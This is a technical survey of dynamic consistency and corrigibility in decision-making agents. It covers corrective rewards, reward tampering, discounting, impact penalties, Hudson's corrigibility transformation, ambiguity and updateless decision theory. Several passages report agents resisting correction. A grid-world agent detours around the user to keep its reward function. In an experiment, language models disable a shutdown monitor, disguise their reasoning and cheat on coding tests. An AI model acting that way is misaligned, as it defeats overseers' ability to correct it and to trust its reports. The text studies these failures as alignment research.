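Here h is the history so far and π is the agent's policy. V*(R, h) is the total reward the agent could expect under R if it maximised R from then on, and V(R′, π, h) is the total it expects under R′ when following π. The agent maximises R′ + C. Like the compensating term for the shutdown button, C offsets whatever the agent would lose or gain through the change.

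| After the door | Bar reward to come | Corrective reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband, no correction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No wristband, no correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband after a correction | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| No wristband after a correction | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sums are the same as for the door reward alone. Going by appearance now scores −1/300 and giving everyone a wristband scores −1/200, so the robot goes by appearance. At the bar, it can no longer change C, so it serves whoever has a wristband.

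Theorem 17 generalises this. Up to the switch, the agent acts optimally for R, as if R would last for ever. After the switch, it acts optimally for R′. The second half holds because the agent has already received C. For the first half, take the expected value of R′ + C before the switch:

E[V(R′, π, h)] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, π, h)] = E[V*(R, h)]

This is what the agent would get if it followed its policy until the switch and then maximised R, so it does best before the switch by pursuing R. It has no reason to prepare for R′ or resist it.

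The theorem assumes that the time of the switch is fixed in advance. Even an agent that could influence the time would not gain by arranging a switch after bad news, because C depends on the actual history h, and V*(R, h) is already low after bad news. The compensated agent, in contrast, did gain when it built an arm to press its button after tails. But the designer has to calculate C with the agent's own probabilities, and the terms no longer cancel if the designer and the agent disagree about the world.

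### Why the correction is unstable

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the correction unstable because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting C. R′ has dropped out of the sum, so before the switch the agent expects the same total however well or badly it will do at the bar. It therefore has no reason to protect the arrangement that produces its later behaviour.

Taken literally, dynamic consistency also fails here. At the door, the robot is indifferent between a plan to serve guests with wristbands and a plan to serve nobody, but at the bar it strictly prefers the first. The usual exception for null events doesn't apply, because the switch is certain.

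Their remedy is to subtract slightly less than the full value of R′:

C(h) = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) · V(R′, π, h)

The agent now expects, before the switch, V*(R, h) plus a fraction ε of what it will earn from R′. It therefore ranks its plans for the bar the same way it will when it gets there, and it loses a little if it spoils the arrangement. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that such an agent would be more stable and would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

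The fraction also restores some of the motive to prepare. In the example, giving everyone a wristband earns the robot 0.495 more per guest at the bar and loses it 1/600 more at the door, so the robot stays honest only if ε is below 1/297. The limit is this low because humans check few guests, so the robot gains little from honesty at the door.

### Agents that consider the change and agents that ignore it

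Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can reach their own reward function, for instance because it is a program on a nearby computer. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward it assigns to the state Sₜ. An ordinary agent at time k maximises the reward it will receive:

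Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over t > k

Such an agent may gain by installing a more generous Θ. Jürgen Schmidhuber's remedy is to make the agent judge the whole future by the reward function it has now:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over t > k

Installing a generous reward function then earns nothing by the current standard. But the standard changes whenever Θ changes, so the agent may spend some time on one task and then undo its own work. To choose well by this standard, the agent also needs a forecast of its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how they make it:

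- An agent that considers its time-inconsistency expects each later action to be the best one for the reward function in force at that time.
- An agent that ignores its time-inconsistency plans as if it would choose every later action to suit Θₖ.

Economists would call the first agent sophisticated and the second naive.

One example is a grid with two rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting point and corrects the reward function if the agent walks past, but the agent can go around. Two other tiles reverse the sign of the reward when the agent steps on them, one for rocks and one for diamonds.

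| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Considers the change | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Ignores the change | Takes the direct route, past the user | Diamonds |

The agent that considers the change predicts that after a correction it would collect the diamond, worth −1 under its current reward function, instead of two rocks worth 2. It therefore goes around the user. Steve Omohundro argued on these grounds that capable agents will want to preserve their goals, but the argument applies only to agents that take future changes to their goals into account. The agent that ignores the change sets off to fetch rocks and expects to keep fetching them whatever the user does, so a detour would only waste time. Once the user has corrected it, it fetches the diamond.

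Everitt and colleagues prove that the ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function under two assumptions. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. It must also be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at any time depends on the state and not on which reward function the agent has at that time. If people can read the agent's reward function, the first assumption fails, and the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

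A third assumption is needed even to show that the agent that considers the change has no motive except to preserve its reward function. The reward function must carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter its reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores the change has no such motive, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

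The ignoring agent accepts correction because it mispredicts its own behaviour. The same error makes it push a rock all the way to the goal area even when a correction is due at any moment, and then it has to push the rock out again. If the user stood a few squares off the direct route, the agent would walk straight past and never receive the correction. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than the user's freedom to change it.

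Designers may get one or the other without intending to. Q-learning, a common training method, values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent will actually take. Everitt and colleagues expect agents trained by Q-learning to ignore changes in their later behaviour and some trained by Sarsa to consider them. The corrective rewards of Armstrong and O'Rourke fit this. Q-learning needs no correction when a new policy takes over. Sarsa needs

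C = α · γ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, a is what the old policy would have done in the next state s′, a′ is what the new policy does, and Q is the estimated value of each.

Another option is to give the agent a single fixed aim, which is to maximise the reward function the user intends, and have it treat the user's corrections as evidence about that function. Corrections then change only the agent's beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and it keeps to its plans. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can, since a correction helps it achieve the aim it already has. But it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how corrections relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relation, and a mistake there affects everything the agent concludes. An agent with such a strong incentive to gather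 information might also interrogate the user by force.

### Discount rates that change with delay

An agent's objective can also change while its reward function stays the same, if the agent discounts later rewards. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. If a delay of n days divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.2n, the $110 is worth 15.3 at first and the $100 is worth 14.3, but 30 days later they are worth 91.7 and 100.

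Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, find the general condition for avoiding such reversals. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. Its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

If the condition holds, all remaining rewards change in value by the same factor, so every plan keeps its rank. The condition is also necessary. When an agent chooses between one reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂, its choice depends on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes, the agent's preference will reverse for some pair of rewards. The coherent distortions of probability satisfied a similar condition.

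Strotz found in the 1950s that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, the agent is consistent only if each extra step reduces the weight by the same factor. This is geometric discounting, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age, which allows many other consistent patterns.

An agent that changes its discount weights by conditionalisation can remain dynamically consistent. Suppose it discounts rewards only because it may not survive to collect them, and let S(t) be its initial probability of surviving until time t. If it is still running at time k, Bayes' rule changes the probability for each later time t to S(t)/S(k). This divides the weight of every future reward by the same number, so the agent stays consistent whatever shape S has. If it instead reused its initial survival probabilities at every step, as though it had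 just started, it would be consistent only if the risk were the same at each step, in which case its discounting is geometric.

Breaking the condition can leave an agent with no reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at step n and collect n/(n + 1), or wait. An agent that cares only about the present step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, because ⅔ is more than ½, ¾ is more than ⅔, and so on, so it never collects anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step, as it planned from the start.

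A fixed lifetime, after which no reward counts, also avoids the problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses one for this reason, but the designer must then know in advance how long the agent will run. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small violations do little harm, since an agent's loss from its later changes of mind, judged by its first set of weights, is limited by how much the weights differ from one time to the next. So rounding errors in a geometric discount can't cause a disaster, and neither can ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant horizon.

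### Side-effect penalties

Some designers add a penalty for side effects to an agent's reward. One such method, attainable utility preservation, penalises each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve some other goal. It measures this change against a baseline, often what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing at that step, so the baseline moves as the agent acts.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalised whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. Suppose this ability is 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue button takes it from 7 squares away to 3 and back to 7. The penalties total 2 × (0.73 − 0.48) = 0.50.

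The red button lies to the south, and the robot can disable its own ability to move south for 20 turns. It then can't reach the button until those turns are over, so the value drops immediately from 0.48 to 0.12 and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.36. After that, walking past the button doesn't change how soon the robot could reach it, so the direct route adds no further penalty. The robot therefore disables its ability to move south.

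Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss to restrict its later choices. Ulysses restricted himself because he would otherwise have stayed on the island. This robot, however, never intended to go south. It gives up that option because the penalty depends on what it could do.

The robot has the same motive when the baseline is fixed at the initial state, so the moving baseline is not the cause. The follow-up post *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to the penalty's use of the best policy available to the agent. A designer could describe the disabled robot as being in a different state where trying to move south has no effect. The penalty is then an ordinary state-dependent reward and the agent is formally consistent, but it still disables itself.

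### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which gave an agent a small bonus δ for accepting a shutdown, also covers any other update to its goal G that arrives through an authorised channel. The agent's immediate reward for an action a in state s is

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse), plus δ if it accepts updates

where Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-term value of a under G if the agent refuses updates now and pursues G from then on. Because refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend anything on blocking updates.

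Like the agent that ignores its time-inconsistency, this agent evaluates its actions as if it would keep its present goal. Unlike that agent, it has a positive reason to accept the update. It also gives later steps no weight in its reward, so it has no earlier preference about them that its later choices could contradict.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if an agent with that goal acts as it would if the goal were certain to survive every authorised update. The main theorem is that the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible without loss of performance. A goal is basic if it doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. The performance guarantee also requires that an action have the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. This condition fails if people can tell what an agent wants and treat it accordingly, though Hudson expects people to be more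 helpful to a corrigible agent.

The agent also receives its reward after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect, so a change to its goal would come too late to raise the reward for making that change. Hudson proves that this protection extends to agents that have learned a somewhat different goal, provided the learned goal agrees with the intended one wherever the agent's goal stays unchanged.

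The performance guarantee covers only rewards received before the first update request. Suppose a job is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −100 if someone interrupts it halfway, while a safer job is worth 9. The agent takes the first job no matter how likely an interruption is, because Q is calculated as if the agent will refuse. Hudson treats this insensitivity as a requirement. A goal is "interruptible" if the prospect of an interruption never affects what the agent does. Only then can people stop an action halfway without giving the agent a reason to plan around them. With a rich enough set of actions, a goal can be interruptible only if its reward depends only on the state and the chosen action, not on the outcome.

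To extend the method to agents that the first agent builds, the designer also subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain in Q, for every action that creates an agent without the same property. Hudson assumes that the designer knows which actions these are, and suggests, as a rough approximation for now, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

Hudson tested the method in a grid where the agent's route crossed a tile that sent an authorised shutdown request 90 per cent of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown about as often as the requests arrived, in 92 per cent of cases, or 89 per cent when a second, unauthorised tile was also active. The figure was below 10 per cent for agents with an ordinary goal, a small or large bonus for shutting down, or no ability to refuse.

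Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73 per cent of cases. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it in 1 per cent of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, because passing the tests was the original goal and the transformation does not change that goal.

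## What an agent can do when its plan and its later preference conflict

An agent that expects to reject its plan later can ignore this, plan around it, or stick to the plan anyway. When their reward was about to change, the robots that Everitt and colleagues studied either ignored the change or planned around it. Agents that weight probabilities by rank and agents that do not know the probabilities face the same choice.

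### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In the 1950s, Strotz described people who keep making plans and abandoning them, people who bind themselves in advance, and people who can't bind themselves and so choose the best plan they will actually follow. Hammond illustrated the difference in 1976 with a potential addict, who can abstain from a drug, or try it and then either stop or continue. At the start he most wants to try it and stop, and least wants to try it and continue. Once he has tried it, he will want to continue.

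A naive chooser ignores the coming change in his preferences. He tries the drug, expecting to stop, and ends up with the outcome he originally ranked worst. A sophisticated chooser predicts that he wouldn't stop, so he abstains. The philosopher Edward McClennen added a third type in 1990, the resolute chooser, who tries the drug and then stops because that was the plan.

In the Allais tree, the agent with r(p) = p² planned to take a certain million and then preferred the gamble.

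| Chooser | What it does | Value when planning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the million, then gambles | 0.985 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Expects to gamble, and gambles | 0.985 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Pays to remove the gamble | 1 minus the fee |
| Resolute | Takes the million as planned | 1 |

The sophisticated agent predicts its later choice but evaluates the overall lottery in one step, so it will pay up to 0.015 (the difference between 1 and 0.985) to bind itself. An agent that folds back instead values this tree at 1.003, so it does not want to bind itself.

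McClennen defends resolute choice because the resolute agent gets the million for free, while the sophisticated agent pays for the same result. But it is hard to explain why the resolute agent should keep to the plan when the time comes, since the gamble is then worth 1.24 to it and the million is worth 1. If it still prefers the gamble, keeping to the plan means acting against its preference, and if the plan has changed its preference, we need to know why a plan should do that.

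The naive and sophisticated agents both conditionalise and ignore branches of the decision tree that can no longer be reached, and their rankings before and after learning new information disagree. Sophistication reduces the harm from this conflict but does not restore dynamic consistency. The resolute agent acts consistently but gives up tree consequentialism, which was Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice.

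### Machina's argument

The conflict in the Allais tree arises only if the agent treats what is left of the tree as the whole tree. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that an agent that departs from expected utility has no reason to do this, because it cares how the outcomes in different branches combine. When one branch closes, the agent has still borne its risk, much as someone who has eaten lunch is in a different position at dinner from someone who hasn't.

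Machina's agent keeps the closed branch in its calculation. At the later choice, it still counts the original 89 per cent chance of a million, so it values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.985, and takes the million. If the closed branch would have paid nothing, it values them at 0.0121 and 0.015, and takes the gamble. Unlike a resolute agent that has to overrule its later preference, this agent never acquires a preference that conflicts with its plan. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and gives up only tree consequentialism.

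Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. If she ignored the closed branch, in which Benjamin would have won, she would have to keep tossing for ever.

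A critic can reply that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without one" are different outcomes. If we describe them separately, the mother can maximise expected utility, ignore closed branches and still refuse to toss again. The example then does not support violating the independence axiom. Machina could also include the risks the agent has borne in the Allais outcomes, but his agent would then be an expected-utility maximiser.

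A second reply is that Machina's agent has to remember outcomes that are no longer possible. Two such agents with the same beliefs, tastes and options may choose differently because of money that neither can now receive. If the agent forgets whether the closed branch would have paid a million or nothing, it doesn't know whether to gamble. It also needs to know where the decision tree begins, because almost any choice comes after many earlier risks and the agent would have to decide which of them still count.

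Defenders of Machina can answer that the opposing argument is circular. Dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism together imply the sure-thing principle, so someone who rejects that principle has already rejected one of the premises. But rejecting the conclusion of any valid argument means rejecting a premise, and a person may find both premises here more plausible than the conclusion. Machina does show that an agent can depart from expected utility without being inconsistent. This doesn't settle whether the agent *should* care about a branch that can no longer occur, and the memory problem is a good practical reason for a designer to prefer an agent that doesn't.

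### An urn with unknown proportions

Siniscalchi's cautious agent, which doesn't know the mix of balls in its urn, faces the same conflict. Economists model such an agent with a set of probability functions, and it judges each bet by the function least favourable to that bet. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

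Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, use a version in which the agent's probability for black ranges from ⅙ to ½ (15 to 45 black balls). Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent guesses red or black and wins 1 if the guess is right. A yellow ball pays a fixed amount, either 1 or 0.

Let b be the probability of black. When yellow pays 1, a plan to name red wins with probability 1 − b, which may be as low as ½, while a plan to name black wins on black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly ⅔. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + b), which ranges from 0.4 if there are 45 black balls to 0.67 if there are 15.

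| | Name red | Name black |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, yellow pays 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Planning, yellow pays 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| After "not yellow" | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to name black but prefers red once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Naming black was attractive because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, which also paid. Once yellow is ruled out, the extra yellow balls no longer make up for a shortage of black ones.

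A naive agent plans to name black but then names red. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch, values the tree at only ½, and would pay up to ⅙ to commit itself to black. A resolute agent names black as planned, without paying to commit itself.

### Choosing a set that fits the news

One repair is to restrict which sets of probabilities the agent may have. Suppose it will learn exactly one of the events E₁, …, Eₙ. Its set is rectangular if it contains every probability function of the form

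Q = Σ P₀(Eᵢ) · Pᵢ(· given Eᵢ)

where P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ are any members of the set. One member supplies the probabilities of the different pieces of news, and others may supply the beliefs that follow each piece.

If the set of priors is rectangular, the agent can find the worst case in stages, first finding the least favourable beliefs after each piece of news and then the least favourable probabilities of the news itself. Folding back therefore gives the same score as evaluating the whole plan at once. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that judges options by the worst case at every point and ignores branches it can no longer reach is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule.

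The set for the urn isn't rectangular, because it links the probability of "not yellow" to the proportion of red among the remaining balls. If there are 45 black balls, "not yellow" has a probability of ⅚ and red then has a probability of 0.4. If there are 15, the two probabilities are ½ and 0.67. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original lets the two probabilities vary independently.

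| With the enlarged set | Name red | Name black |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, yellow pays 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Planning, yellow pays 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| After "not yellow" | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The agent now prefers red throughout, satisfies dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism, and conditionalises every member of its set. But the repair removes the preference for black that it had when yellow paid 1, which was the reason for using a set of probabilities. The enlarged set also contains a function that combines ⅚ with 0.67, giving red a probability of 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

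Epstein and Schneider answer that the set represents the agent's preferences, which also reflect its reasoning about later choices, so it needn't be a list of the urns the agent considers possible. They concede, however, that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn case.

In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) treat a set of probabilities as a panel of experts and show how to enlarge the panel until it is rectangular. In their version of the urn, there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. An agent who uses the enlarged panel prefers a bet on red, which wins on 30 balls and has a worst-case value of 1/9, to a bet on black or yellow, which wins on 60 balls and has a worst-case value of 0. They accept this reversal as a sign that the coming news has made the situation more uncertain. They also quote an objection by Ghirardato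 and two co-authors, who think that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that the unknown probabilities don't affect. The reversal supports the objection, because the agent knew the chance of winning either bet before anyone mentioned the news.

Rectangularity is more natural where an agent forms its beliefs one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by 1 at each step, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is in some range, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. If the chance can be anywhere in that range at every step, whatever happened before, the agent's set of probability distributions is rectangular and the agent never wants to abandon a plan.

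A set can be rectangular for one kind of news and not for another. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, the original urn set is rectangular but the enlarged set isn't. A designer who uses this repair therefore has to know in advance what the agent will learn and in what order. The restriction takes a different form in other models. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive a similar condition for agents that average over their probability functions instead of using the worst one, and find that it holds in fewer cases than one might expect.

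In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2020) denies that the urn reveals any inconsistency. He describes an investor in a company that is testing a drug, where regular, good and bad results correspond to the urn's three colours. The investor may think that the company could publish nothing, even if a theorist assumes that she will learn only whether the results are bad. Her initial choice then covers both publication and silence. If she would choose one option after "not bad" and the other after silence, either initial choice agrees with one of her later preferences.

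Hill thinks dynamic consistency should apply to the tree the agent has in mind. He proves that if the investor has the theorist's tree in mind, her beliefs must be rectangular, so an investor with Ellsberg's preferences must have a different tree in mind. This is a good defence of people whose expectations we don't know. It helps less with an agent that has been told exactly what news to expect, because Hill's principle then restricts its beliefs in the same way as Epstein and Schneider's.

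### Updating with the closed branch in mind

The other way to restore consistency is to keep the agent's initial preferences and change how it updates. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) have the agent discard some of its priors when it learns something new and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. Which priors it discards depends on its plan and on what else it could have chosen.

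If yellow pays 1 and the agent planned to name black, it can keep only the probability distributions in its set under which black is at least as probable as red. After the agent learns "not yellow", the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, so naming red is worth 0.4 and naming black is worth 0.5. If yellow pays nothing and the agent planned to name red, it keeps the distributions under which red is at least as probable as black, and the probability of red ranges from 0.5 to 0.67. The agent carries out its plan in both cases.

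Hanany and Klibanoff use a safe option to show that an agent can't avoid this dependence on the plan by always giving each colour a probability of ½, even though those beliefs would make it willing to name whichever colour it planned. In the present urn, suppose the agent can also take 0.55 for certain if the ball isn't yellow. This doesn't change its plans. If yellow pays 1, the safe option is worth 0.625, less than the 0.67 from naming black, and if yellow pays nothing, it is worth 0.275, less than the 0.33 from naming red. But an agent that gave each colour a probability of ½ would abandon both plans and take the 0.55. To keep to them, it must give black a probability of at least 0.55 if yellow pays 1 and red at least 0.55 if yellow pays nothing, so no single set of updated beliefs supports both plans.

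This repair gives up tree consequentialism and part of conditionalisation. The agent conditionalises the members it keeps, but it discards others because they don't support its plan, even though the evidence hasn't refuted them. A detective would be doing something similar if he dropped every hypothesis that made his original strategy look bad. Such an update is hard to defend as a description of what the agent believes, and makes more sense as a device for producing the planned choice.

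It also falls short of full dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain optimal, and they prove that no rule of this kind can preserve the whole ranking of plans. These rules can't always preserve a strict preference for the best plan either. Suppose the agent can choose any mixture of two bets that both pay 1 on yellow. One pays 1 on red and 2 on black, and the other pays 3 on red and nothing on black. Beforehand, the agent strictly prefers an equal mixture, because it's the only one whose value doesn't depend on the number of black balls. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the equal mixture remains optimal only if the lowest probability of red is exactly ½, and then the agent is indifferent between it and some mixtures it had ranked lower.

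Maximum-likelihood updating, an older rule, has a fixed assumption about the closed branch built into it. The rule keeps only the members of the set that gave the news the highest probability. In the urn, "not yellow" is most probable if there are 45 black balls, so red gets 0.4 and black gets 0.6, and the agent always names black. This matches its plan if yellow pays 1 but not if yellow pays nothing. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1993, for a class of preferences that includes this example, that the agent ranks its remaining options as if it had just missed the best possible outcome, as Cheng (2021) explains in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*.

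Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, replaces this fixed assumption with what the closed branch would actually have paid. Each member of the agent's set consists of a measure m, which works like a probability function but needn't sum to 1, and a constant bonus c. The agent values an option f at

min over (m, c) of [ m(f) + c ]

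where m(f) is the sum of each state's measure times the utility of f there. When the agent learns E, it deletes the other states from m and adds to c whatever those states contributed to the plan. If yellow pays 1, the extreme members of the urn set change as follows.

| Black balls | Measure of red | Measure of black | Bonus from yellow | Name red | Name black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ⅓ | ⅙ | ½ | 0.83 | 0.67 |
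| 45 | ⅓ | ½ | ⅙ | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The worst cases are 0.50 for red and 0.67 for black, as they were when the agent was planning, so it names black. If yellow pays nothing, the bonuses are zero and the worst cases are 0.33 for red and 0.17 for black, so it names red. The theory then rescales the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. If yellow pays 1, the rescaled values are 0.4 for red and 0.6 for black, the same as under maximum-likelihood updating.

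This method preserves the whole ranking of plans that agree outside E, because it computes the same numbers before and after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result doesn't apply, since it covers only agents whose updated set consists of ordinary probability functions. The update needs only the payment in the closed branch and doesn't depend on which options the agent had.

The infra-Bayesian agent gives up tree consequentialism, for the same reason as Machina's agent. It also changes conditionalisation. Bayes' rule would divide each measure in the set by the probability that measure gave to "not yellow", so that all the measures count equally afterwards. Infra-Bayesian updating skips that division, so the measures keep their original scale. If the set has only one measure, the missing division and the bonus affect every option in the same way, and the agent ranks its options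 as it would under Bayes' rule.

### Choosing without updating

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a policy that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its original probabilities. It then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes, rather than choosing again with updated probabilities.

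Such an agent still responds to evidence, since its policy can be to carry an umbrella only if there are clouds. If it maximises expected utility and its choice in one branch doesn't affect what happens in others, it acts exactly like an agent that conditionalises, by the theorem on Bayes' rule. It can also report updated probabilities when asked.

The two agents choose differently when the outcome in a closed branch depends on what the agent would do in the open one. In Vladimir Nesov's 2009 example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Utility is assumed to equal money.

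| | Heads | Tails | Before the toss | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Policy of refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that conditionalises refuses to pay after tails, though before the toss it would have paid up to $4,950 to commit itself to paying. The updateless agent pays. The first agent hasn't violated dynamic consistency as defined here, because the condition compares plans that give the same result outside E, and these two plans give different results on heads. But this agent has the same motive to bind itself as one that violates the condition.

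An agent with uneven probability weights or a set of probabilities can choose updatelessly by scoring each policy once, at the start. It then takes the million in the Allais tree and bets on black in the urn when yellow pays 1. It acts like Machina's agent and gives up tree consequentialism for the same reason. It also stops using conditionalisation to guide its choices.

The obvious objection to this policy is that after tails the agent hands over $100 when it is certain to get nothing in return. Defenders of the policy answer that agents who follow it are richer on average. That is true across both outcomes of the coin toss, but the agent already knows which side came up, and the dispute is about whether the average should still matter to it. Lewis's betting argument gave the earlier standpoint the same priority, but the employer there had agreed to both prices herself, whereas Nesov's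 agent may not have considered the bet until it heard that it had lost.

Updateless choice also makes the agent depend permanently on its original probabilities. If these omit something, or the agent finds an error in the reasoning behind them, the theory needs another rule for correcting them, and that rule will reintroduce some kind of updating.

For an agent with a shutdown button, the worst case is that someone presses the button when the agent's original weights gave that event zero weight. An agent that recovers its ordinary weights will then shut down, but an updateless agent keeps using the zero weight, so even after the press it ranks a policy of shutting down exactly equal to a policy of ignoring the button.

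## Tests for a modified agent: exploitation, information and self-modification

A designer who knows which condition an agent violates still has to find out whether the violation does any harm. Decision theorists have four main tests for this: whether a trader could exploit the agent, whether it would turn down free information, whether it can trust the probabilities it expects to have later, and whether it would keep its own design if it could rewrite itself.

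### Exploitation by a trader who knows no more than the agent

An agent falls victim to a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. The argument's two premises are that an otherwise rational agent with certain preferences would pay in some such situation, and that preferences with this effect are irrational.

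Gustafsson's example is a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can lead him back to his first contract, $60 poorer. A professor who foresees this can stop partway, but the dean can change the order of the offers. He first offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap it for the associate post, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant post. The professor knows he would accept the last swap, so at the second offer he would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate one. To avoid ending up there, he pays the $20, although he could have kept his post for nothing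 by refusing all three offers.

The sophisticated agent in the Allais tree does the same by paying to remove the gamble, since it could have declined the gamble later for free. One objection is that neither agent could make its later self refuse. Gustafsson replies that the argument is aimed at the preferences, which are why the later self won't refuse.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the argument to agents that treat known and unknown chances differently, whatever formula those agents use. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The agent would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. Someone draws a ball from each urn and announces whether the colours match.

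If they match, a bet on red pays the same on either urn, so the agent is indifferent. If they don't, a bet on known black pays exactly when a bet on unknown red does. If the agent would then consider known black at least as good as known red, it would also consider unknown red at least as good as known red, so it can foresee that either announcement will end its preference for known red over unknown red. If it would instead consider known red better than known black, either announcement will end its preference for known black over unknown black. Elga and Gustafsson argue that an agent that foresees such a reversal is open to a money pump, even if it doesn't assume that it would choose rationally after an irrational choice.

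The proof assumes complete and transitive preferences and a form of tree consequentialism. Elga and Gustafsson defend the latter with the example of a lottery on the numbers 1 to 500. Once you know that the winning number is 5 or 18, what a ticket would have paid on the other numbers shouldn't affect its value. Machina would reject this premise, and the argument doesn't apply to his agent or to infra-Bayesian and updateless agents. An agent with a rectangular set of probabilities is safe only if the set is rectangular for the information the agent actually receives, which here is whether the colours match.

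These arguments measure the loss by the agent's own preferences. A compensated agent that can't influence its shutdown button passes, because it maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function. A trader also can't make it lose money for certain, because it would have to lose even when nobody presses the button, and in those cases it bets like any expected-utility maximiser.

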